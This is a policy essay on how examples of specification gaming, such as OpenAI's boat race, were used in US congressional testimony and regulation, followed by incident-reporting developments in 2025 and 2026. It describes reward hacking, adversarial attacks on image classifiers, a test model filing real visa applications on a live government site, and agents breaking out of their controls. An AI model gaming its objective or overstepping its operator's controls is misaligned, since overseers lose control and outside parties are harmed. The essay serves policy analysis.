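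Clark described the boat circling its lagoon and setting itself on fire, and a simulated robot arm that OpenAI had trained to move a hockey puck across a table. The robot moved the whole table instead. Clark argued that this would be dangerous in a real setting, and that safety systems on the robot wouldn't be enough because the behaviour showed that other surprises could occur during training. He also cited an evolved four-legged agent that trapped a ball in its leg joint so that it could wiggle along without dropping it, and a game-playing agent that killed itself at the end of level one to avoid losing in level two. He referred the committee to Krakovna's list for more examples.

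His account of the boat race differs from the 2016 post he had co-written. He told the committee that the boat had "found a bug in the game", whereas the post attributes the problem to OpenAI's choice of score. He also said that OpenAI had observed that points usually went with winning, but in the post the researchers had only assumed that the score would reflect the aim. These are small slips, but a manufacturer could quote his testimony to dismiss such cases as software bugs. The post is therefore the better source for an official to quote.

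Clark told Congress about the boat race but cautioned against making too much of it, which seems about right for 2019. He separated failures of *process*, meaning the way people build and test a system, from failures of the *learning algorithm*, among which he counted the boat race. He considered process failures more numerous and more consequential at the time. Algorithm failures might matter in the long term, he wrote, but were "not as commonly seen in the wild today". He also pointed out that reinforcement learning was still mainly a research subject.

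Both of his examples of process failures involved named products. Google Photos had labelled a Black man as a gorilla, and the health news site STAT had reported that IBM's Watson recommended unsafe cancer treatments. The National Science and Technology Council had used a photo-captioning failure of the same kind as an example three years earlier.

Clark also described a mixture of the two kinds of failure, using an example that was his best link between the boat and ordinary life. He explained that companies train recommendation engines to maximise engagement, which can lead people to watch more of whatever engages them. This can sometimes correlate with extremist content. He blamed both the misspecified objective and the companies, which hadn't studied the effects on their users closely enough. He thought many of the hardest problems were of this mixed kind. He was right to claim only a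 possible correlation with extremist content, since in 2019 nobody had shown that the ranking objective caused the harm.

He asked the government to test commercial and deployed systems continuously for harmful failures "such as bias", to be more open about the AI that agencies buy, and to spend more on research. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) might develop a set of bias tests. None of his requests concerned loopholes in objectives. The boat example supported only his case for more academic research, including safety research, which was a sensible request to make of a committee that oversees science.

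*House Science Committee Hosts Hearing on Societal and Ethical Implications*, a summary by the Consortium of Social Science Associations (COSSA), lists bias, the changing nature of work, and the effects of AI on the economy and healthcare as the subjects that members and witnesses discussed. Confirming that no member took up the boat example would require checking the full transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which includes an entry for Clark in its appendix of answers to members' written questions.

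### Attacks on image classifiers

Adversarial examples rivaled specification gaming as the standard laboratory case of AI going wrong. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Clark put these first in his list of algorithm failures and cited a 2014 paper on them by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues.

A toy classifier shows why such small changes can work. Suppose it multiplies each of the 100,000 brightness values in a picture by a weight of plus or minus 0.01, adds up the results, and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. Nobody would see the difference if every value changed by one step on a scale of 256. If the changes are random, most of them cancel out and the total typically moves by about 3. But an attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that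 they all push the total the same way. The total then moves by 100,000 × 0.01, or 1,000, which could easily change the answer.

Other attacks are more visible. Clark mentioned researchers who pasted an elephant into an ordinary picture and found that classifiers failed to recognise other things in it. At the 2018 hearing, Brockman described a patch that anyone could print and stick on an object to make a computer identify it as something else. A patch on a stop sign, he said, could confuse a self-driving car.

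In Brockman's stop sign example, an outsider exploits the classifier's weaknesses. That isn't specification gaming, because the classifier isn't finding a way to raise its own score. But the stop sign and the boat were about equally weak as evidence of harm, since neither had hurt anyone.

The stop sign example had other advantages. It involves a familiar product on roads that already have a regulator, and the danger needs no explanation. It also involves an attacker, so it suited Brockman's answer to a congressman's question about AI and crime. With the boat example, a listener has to be told what a reward function is and then has to imagine another machine in which the same mistake would matter.

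### What the documents contain

The table shows how each document treated specification gaming, what other evidence it used, and what it recommended. It includes a later brief by Rudner and Toner for comparison.

| Document | Specification gaming | Other evidence | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Reward hacking, illustrated by an imaginary cleaning robot | Biased risk scores, predictive policing, an offensive photo caption | Checks on AI that agencies use or fund; research; progress in safety engineering |
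| Clark, April 2018 | None | Deepfakes, malicious use, bias, job losses | Ethical norms, education and retraining, measurement |
| Brockman, June 2018 | One phrase about a poorly specified goal, under AGI | Fake images and video; bias and privacy | Measurement, international coordination |
| Clark, 26 June 2019 | Boat race, hockey puck, two cases of unexpected exploits | Photo label, Watson, adversarial examples, recommendation engines | Bias tests, openness about government purchases, research funding |
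| Rudner and Toner, December 2021 | Boat race, tic-tac-toe player, simulated robots | Social media, Amazon's hiring tool | Research, and two questions to ask about any use of machine learning |

The vocabulary varies so much that searching for a single term can mislead. A search for "reward hacking" finds the cleaning robot in the White House report but misses Clark's account of the boat, which is under the heading "Mis-specified rewards". Searching for either phrase would miss Brockman's "poorly-specified goal". Before claiming that a policy document ignored the subject, an official should also search for "proxy", "objective", "unintended" and "loophole", and read the footnotes, since Clark refers to Krakovna's list in one.

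These documents are also all American, and none of them is a law. In 2019 the EU's expert group on AI published its ethics guidelines, the OECD adopted its AI principles and NIST published a plan for technical standards. The European Commission followed with a white paper in February 2020 and an impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021. The documents discussed above don't show whether any of these other texts left out specification gaming, so each would have to be searched separately.

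### Why the examples had so little influence

Part of the reason may be that nobody used the examples to ask for a rule, so officials had no such argument to reject. In 2018, Brockman and Clark asked for measurement, coordination, education and norms. When the boat example finally appeared in testimony, it accompanied a request for research.

An obvious reason why people who knew the examples didn't make more of them is that nobody had been harmed, and the witnesses came close to saying so. Clark said such failures were less common in real-world use, and Brockman thought that problems in existing systems were the easiest to act on, although OpenAI itself concentrated on AGI. The White House council gave its firmest recommendations where it could point to documented cases.

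But the same people used other examples that had no victims either. In April 2018 Clark told Congress that there was "no indication anyone was harmed as a direct consequence of DeepFakes", though the celebrities whose faces had been put into pornographic films may have considered themselves harmed. Nobody had used a cleaning robot to deliver a bomb. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2019), from 13 June 2019, explained why OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. The company feared misuse, though it was uncertain about the threat and didn't know how to gather evidence about it systematically. So OpenAI acted on a hazard without waiting for an incident, and told Congress that it had.

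Witnesses seem to have chosen examples more for whether people outside the laboratory could already use the technology than for whether it had hurt anyone. Free deepfake software was on the internet, companies were selling biased classifiers, and GPT-2's smaller versions were public by the time Clark discussed them. The boat agent had not been released or sold. This is an inference from a handful of documents, and no witness explained how he chose his examples. Each hearing also had its own subject, and a witness at a hearing on deepfakes will naturally talk about deepfakes.

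The lack of a usable test was probably just as important. The evidence for this is more direct, because Clark discussed both bias and misspecified rewards in the same testimony but could propose a government test only for bias. Researchers had already built datasets for measuring bias in finished products. A tester can run the same set of photographs through every face recognition system on the market and compare the error rates. Testers can't do this for loopholes, because each loophole depends on a particular product's objective, which they usually don't know. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had offered a test in 2017, but only for small worlds that the researchers had built. As late as December 2021, Rudner and Toner reported that no widely applicable evaluation protocol could ensure that a system would do what its designers wanted.

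The association with distant risks from general AI also did some damage, and the advocates were partly responsible for it. Bostrom and Brockman both presented the problem as one for the future. The White House had announced in 2016 that such concerns should have little effect on current policy, so presenting the problem this way came close to asking officials to set it aside. The association was avoidable, since Kozak had done without it and the council itself had treated reward hacking as a practical matter.

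Alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) had plenty of access to policymakers in Washington, so another common explanation, that too few of them took part in policymaking, doesn't fit what happened there. Amodei spoke at a White House workshop, and MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI all responded to the consultation. One of the people who wrote up the boat example testified to the House three times in fifteen months. The membership lists of the European and OECD expert groups would help show whether researchers had similar access there.

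Regulators' separate areas of responsibility are a more plausible obstacle. A transport department can deal with misread stop signs and a justice department with risk scores, but no American agency was responsible for reward functions in general. The National Science and Technology Council wanted to work through existing regulations, and Brockman told the House in 2018 that he saw no need for a new agency. Persons said at the same hearing that risks always depend on context, so those in automated vehicles will differ from those in financial services. This makes it harder to use an example from a video game, which falls in no agency's sector. But none of these documents shows an agency turning down a specification gaming case for that reason, so this explanation is an inference.

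The general idea spread further than the examples. By 2020 it appeared in the White House's guidance on regulating AI, without an example. The guidance doesn't show whether the boat race helped to spread the idea among the people who advised the drafters or the drafters found it obvious.

### A brief written for policymakers

Rudner and Toner wrote their 2021 brief to explain specification problems to a policy audience. They mention the boat, the tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents, and simulated robots that "surfed" on boxes, but largely set these examples aside. They concede that the simplest cases, such as a robot exploiting a simulator bug, usually become obvious long before anyone deploys the system, and that catching them is a job for engineers and "less relevant for high-level decision-makers".

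They thought policymakers should worry about slower failures that don't show up in testing, and they chose two examples from business. One was social media, where they wrote only that extremist content "appears" to be highly engaging for some users. The other was a tool Amazon built to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people it had hired, so the tool favoured applicants who resembled them. It marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers discovered this after several months, and it is unclear how much anyone used the tool.

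Like the health algorithm in the *Science* study, the Amazon tool is a real product with a bad proxy, and readers can see at once who it could harm. But neither system found a loophole, and nobody has measured the harm in Amazon's case.

Rudner and Toner also expected specification problems to do limited damage in simple applications. Most machine learning systems in use in 2021 were of this kind, doing narrow, well-defined jobs such as recommending products or spotting credit card fraud. They suggested that policymakers ask two questions about any proposed use: what objective has the developer specified, and what perverse behaviour could come from optimising it? A regulator can put both questions to a company without first proving that examples such as the boat in a video game caused harm.

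## Choosing a measure that weak evidence can support

The evidence a regulator needs depends on how much harm the measure would do if it were a mistake. Needlessly asking a company what its product optimises wastes some paperwork, but a mistaken ban does far more harm because it takes something useful away from people. A pre-2020 example of specification gaming may therefore be enough to justify asking the company, but not enough to justify a ban.

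### The dispute over how much evidence to demand

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Zoe Lofgren and other California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing it, and he vetoed it. Casper and colleagues quote Lofgren's group and Newsom as examples of the case for waiting. Lofgren's group saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models led to mass casualties or harmful weapons, and worried about American competitiveness. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

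Their case is reasonable. The costs of a rule begin at once, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. A regulator who doesn't yet understand a failure may also require the wrong fix. The gaming catalogues support that second point, since Ofria's first two attempts to stop his digital organisms from cheating looked sensible but didn't work. Martin Casado, an investor whom Casper and colleagues also quote, says lawmakers should first find out what risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The Niskanen Center made a similar demand in 2016, asking for a quantifiable risk.

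Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence won't emerge on its own, because companies hold much of it and have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched it and never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A regulator that demands strong evidence before making any rule could wait a very long time if only a rule would make companies produce that evidence.

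Tobacco and fossil fuels are their main precedents. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic steps. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside one from Lofgren's letter, with the subjects blacked out, and invite readers to guess which is which. The exercise is effective but proves less than it seems to, because people can use the same words when the evidence really is missing. The doctor was discounting evidence that existed, since the US Surgeon General had already concluded by 1965 that smoking caused lung cancer. Someone who was unconvinced by the boat race in 2019 had no such evidence to discount.

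Ozone depletion is a better precedent for the catalogued cases. According to a history of these debates quoted by Casper and colleagues, scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. A regulator could likewise use a list of gaming cases as a reason to look for similar failures.

Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a position between the two in a 2024 essay, asking for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticise the essay's milestones as too vague to act on, and report that five of its authors had company ties it didn't disclose. By July 2025 Bommasani's group had a more concrete position, and had listed several such ties. They want policy to both draw on evidence and produce more of it. They recommend that governments encourage testing before release, require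 major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. They too cite tobacco and fossil fuel companies as a warning about using uncertainty to justify inaction.

This leaves less disagreement than the papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues separate *process* regulation, which governs how developers do their work, from *substantive* regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. For food, a required nutrition label is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a process law that requires large developers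 to publish their safety frameworks and report certain incidents. The two sides still disagree about the expensive measures and about how far to compel companies rather than encourage them.

Casper and colleagues go too far when they treat the downside of process rules as practically negligible. It may be negligible for the few companies that build the largest models, which are the ones they have in mind. But the pre-2020 cases involve small systems, and almost any firm that trains software on a score could have the same problem. A duty on all of them would create paperwork for thousands of firms whose products can't hurt anyone. An official who relies on these cases should therefore limit the duty to a named type of product.

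### Six measures, from the least evidence to the most

| Measure | Evidence it needs | Could the pre-2020 cases have supported it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | A mechanism worth studying | Yes |
| Disclosure of objectives and known failures | A mechanism, and a type of product in which it could matter | Yes, for that type of product |
| Incident reporting | The same, and a workable definition of what to report | Partly |
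| Pre-release testing | A plausible injury, and a test that would detect the fault | Only in narrow cases |
| Licensing | A significant risk across a whole class of products, and evidence that a licence would reduce it | No |
| Prohibition | A serious risk that cheaper measures can't control | No |

The order is a judgement and assumes a typical version of each measure. A reporting duty with ruinous fines could need more justification than a simple test, and a ban on a feature that nobody uses could need very little.

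*Research funding* is the easiest measure to justify, because the cases prove that the mechanism exists. They also indicate what to fund. In 2018 a funder could have paid for the survey of practitioners that Lehman and colleagues suggested, or for controlled experiments like those Pan and colleagues published four years later.

*Disclosure* would require a developer to state what score its system maximises, what the system is for, and any known way of raising the score without achieving that purpose. The catalogued cases fit this measure unusually well because every one involved a gap between a score and a purpose. A statement of purpose written in advance would also settle most arguments about whether a system was gaming its score.

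Disclosure could expose trade secrets, so Casper and colleagues propose giving regulators the full documents and the public a redacted version. A harder problem is that a duty to disclose *known* failures gives companies a reason not to look for them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of similar developers, so that a lack of documentation would count against the defendant. A regulator could also require developers to describe how they searched for failures.

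NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines *incident reporting* as sending a formal notification to a designated government body. The old cases support this measure less directly. The boat race did not harm anyone or come close to it, so a duty to report harm or near misses would not have produced a report. But the cases show that researchers tend to fix strange behaviour and move on, so a regulator who doesn't ask is unlikely to hear about it. Reports would also need to include the number of systems in use, or the regulator would have another list with no denominator.

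Pre-release testing costs money and delays products, and in 2019 nobody had a general test for loopholes, so a narrow rule would have been easier to defend. Feldt's aircraft controllers got perfect scores because an error in the simulator turned huge forces into zero. A regulator of safety-critical controls could have cited that case to support requiring that any controller developed in one simulator be tested in a second, independently written one before installation. The second simulator would probably have exposed the error, and engineers could see how the requirement addressed the fault.

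The cases don't justify *licensing*, under which nobody may sell a product until an official approves it. The regulator would have to show that the whole class of products is risky and that its examiners can tell good products from bad ones. The cases support *prohibition* even less, and it's unclear what a regulator would prohibit, since a ban on training with proxies would cover most machine learning. The catalogues also contain some evidence against a ban. Sims and Weimer solved many of their problems with a better score or an extra test, and a regulator proposing a ban would have to explain why such remedies aren't enough.

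### When a testing duty pays for itself

A calculation shows what is missing from the case for compulsory testing. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose a rule would make every developer of hospital scheduling software search its scoring system for loopholes before release. The search costs 2 million dollars per product. Without it, there is some probability that the product will game its score badly enough to cause a loss of 500 million dollars. If the search always prevents that loss, it pays for itself when

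probability × 500 million ≥ 2 million

so the loss has to be at least 0.4 percent likely. In other words, searching 250 products costs 500 million dollars, which is worth spending if at least one of the 250 would otherwise have caused the loss.

No search catches everything. If it prevents only a share of the losses, the threshold becomes

cost / (share prevented × loss)

| Share of losses prevented | Probability at which the duty pays for itself |
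|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 1% | 40% |

The catalogues list cases of gaming but not the total number of systems those cases were drawn from, so they can't show whether the true probability is above or below any of these thresholds. Even a known rate of gaming wouldn't settle this, because most gaming doesn't cause 500 million dollars in losses.

Suppose 10 percent of these products game their scores. If one in ten of those goes unnoticed long enough to cause the loss, the probability of the loss is 1 percent, and a search that prevents half the losses is worth its cost. If only one in a hundred does, the probability is 0.1 percent, and even a search that prevents every loss is not worth its cost. The master list describes no financial losses, so it doesn't help in choosing between one in ten and one in a hundred.

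The same formula explains why disclosure comes higher in the ranking. Suppose a disclosure form costs 50,000 dollars per product and prevents only one loss in twenty, because now and then a buyer reads it and asks a good question. Its threshold is 50,000 / (0.05 × 500 million), or 0.2 percent, which is half that of the perfect search. A feeble measure can be the better buy if it is cheap enough. (Nobody knows whether a real form would prevent one loss in twenty, so this too would need evidence.)

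A regulator could try to learn the probability by requiring the search for just 20 products, at a cost of 40 million dollars. The trial should count the loopholes that developers find, which are likely to be much more common than losses, and record what each could have done to a patient. Even if each of 20 unsearched products had a 0.4 percent chance of causing a loss, the chance of seeing any would be about 8 percent, so counting losses among them would be nearly useless.

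A regulator may reasonably impose a duty that costs somewhat more than it saves on average, because the developer pays for the search while strangers suffer the loss. Deciding that protecting those strangers justifies the extra cost is a value judgement, and the regulator should state it openly instead of using an optimistic probability to make the duty appear to break even.

### Two ways to cite the boat race

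Here is a sentence for a regulatory proposal that overclaims:

> The 2016 CoastRunners incident proved that AI systems routinely hack their objectives and cause harm, so developers must test every system before release.

And here is one that should survive a challenge:

> OpenAI reported in 2016 that an agent trained to maximise its score in a video game learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race. This harmed nobody, but it shows that training on a proxy can reward behaviour the designers did not want. The agency therefore proposes that makers of delivery-scheduling software disclose what score their products maximise.

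An opponent would first attack the word "incident", since OpenAI itself called the behaviour harmless. The second version makes clear at once that nobody was hurt, so an opponent would gain nothing by pointing it out.

"Routinely" is a claim about frequency, so it needs a count of all the cases examined, including those where no gaming occurred. One experiment is enough to support "can". "AI systems" is too broad because it includes products that don't learn from a score. "Hack" suggests that the agent knew it was cheating, whereas "learned to circle for points" describes what happened.

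The two versions differ most in their conclusions. The first uses a video game to justify compulsory testing of everything, with no evidence that the tests would work, while the second ends with a request for disclosure from the makers of one kind of product. An opponent could still object that a delivery scheduler is too different from the boat in the game. The agency should have an answer ready, such as evidence that some schedulers learn from a score that rises with each attempted delivery. Without such evidence, it should name a different product or leave the boat out.

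The agency should cite OpenAI's original post rather than a retelling. It could add the health algorithm as separate evidence that a bad proxy has hurt people.

### What officials did in 2025 and 2026

Some reporting duties predate the Hugging Face breach, which gave officials an outside victim to point to. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted the EU and Brazil as having incident-reporting rules and the United States as having none. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, and a separate duty under the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

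Neither law's definition names specification gaming or reward hacking. California's comes closest, with a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The boat agent wouldn't qualify because it didn't deceive anyone. The clause also requires that the deception happen outside a test designed to provoke it and that it materially increase the risk of catastrophe.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it may not have been a response to the breach.

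On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Each is more than 50 pages long, according to a person familiar with the investigation cited in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency had sent subpoenas. When the investigation became public, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

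The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, was an unlikely person to lead this. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that two years earlier Ferguson dissented from a settlement with an AI writing company, arguing that an unfairness case requires proof of substantial injury that people can't avoid. According to Walker, Ferguson has also accused AI firms of frightening the public into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. But demanding documents is consistent with his dissent, because agencies do it to look for proof they don't yet have. It is also a mandatory form of disclosure, near the top of the ranking, and the FTC started there even though outsiders had already been affected.

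Some state officials went further. Walker reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court in September for a temporary injunction against OpenAI over allegedly inadequate safety measures. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That claim is about what OpenAI told its users, so it doesn't depend on how the chatbot was trained.

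Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form and looked for the real one when the practice version failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications. After the disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told all AI companies in October that they must disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force called this an obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

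A week later, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to Hoefer, a "super intelligence control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, which create a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

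This definition only partly overlaps with specification gaming. The Hugging Face agents fit both because they broke out of their limits in pursuit of a score. The boat stayed inside its game and broke no control, so it would not meet the definition however many points it collected. An agent that crossed a boundary would meet it even without raising any score. An official who cites the guidance as recognition of reward hacking would therefore be claiming too much.

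One official text, Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), lists "reward hacking and specification gaming" alongside hallucinations as an example of AI malfunction. But the text is a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, and it gives only a working definition, under which a malfunction must cause harm to count as an incident. The slides suggest limiting the harms to areas such as national security and public safety, and they don't mention any particular case. In November NIST was considering guidance on malfunctions as a possible second part of its incident-response standard, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. That guidance would be the natural place for a more lasting official reference to gaming.

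People outside government described the problem more directly. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and also cheat outside them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security company executive counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80. He complains that the federal guidance addresses the companies running the tests and offers little to the organisations their agents intrude on.

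Thallam (2026), a sceptic, argues in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* that the same events resulted from faulty test environments, which years-old security standards could have prevented, and that the models did not outsmart anyone. But he too thinks Congress could plausibly set up incident reporting. People who disagree about the cause can agree on this measure because the reports would help settle the question.

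Reporting soon ran into a problem Casper and colleagues had described, that a company's written evidence of danger can be used against it. In November the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. The two accounts disagree on whether the relief protects AI developers that report incidents or companies that are attacked, so an official should check the task force's own wording before relying on either.

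Testing and research got less attention. Shorouk News reports that pre-release testing remained voluntary under a June executive order. The government's own testing centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Justice Department announced an AI task force on 5 November, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its targets as foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, which is a different problem from a system that games its objective.

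In early December the White House set out the next steps for a non-binding agreement that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are complying. When the companies signed, Walker observed that the commitments were similar to what they were already doing.
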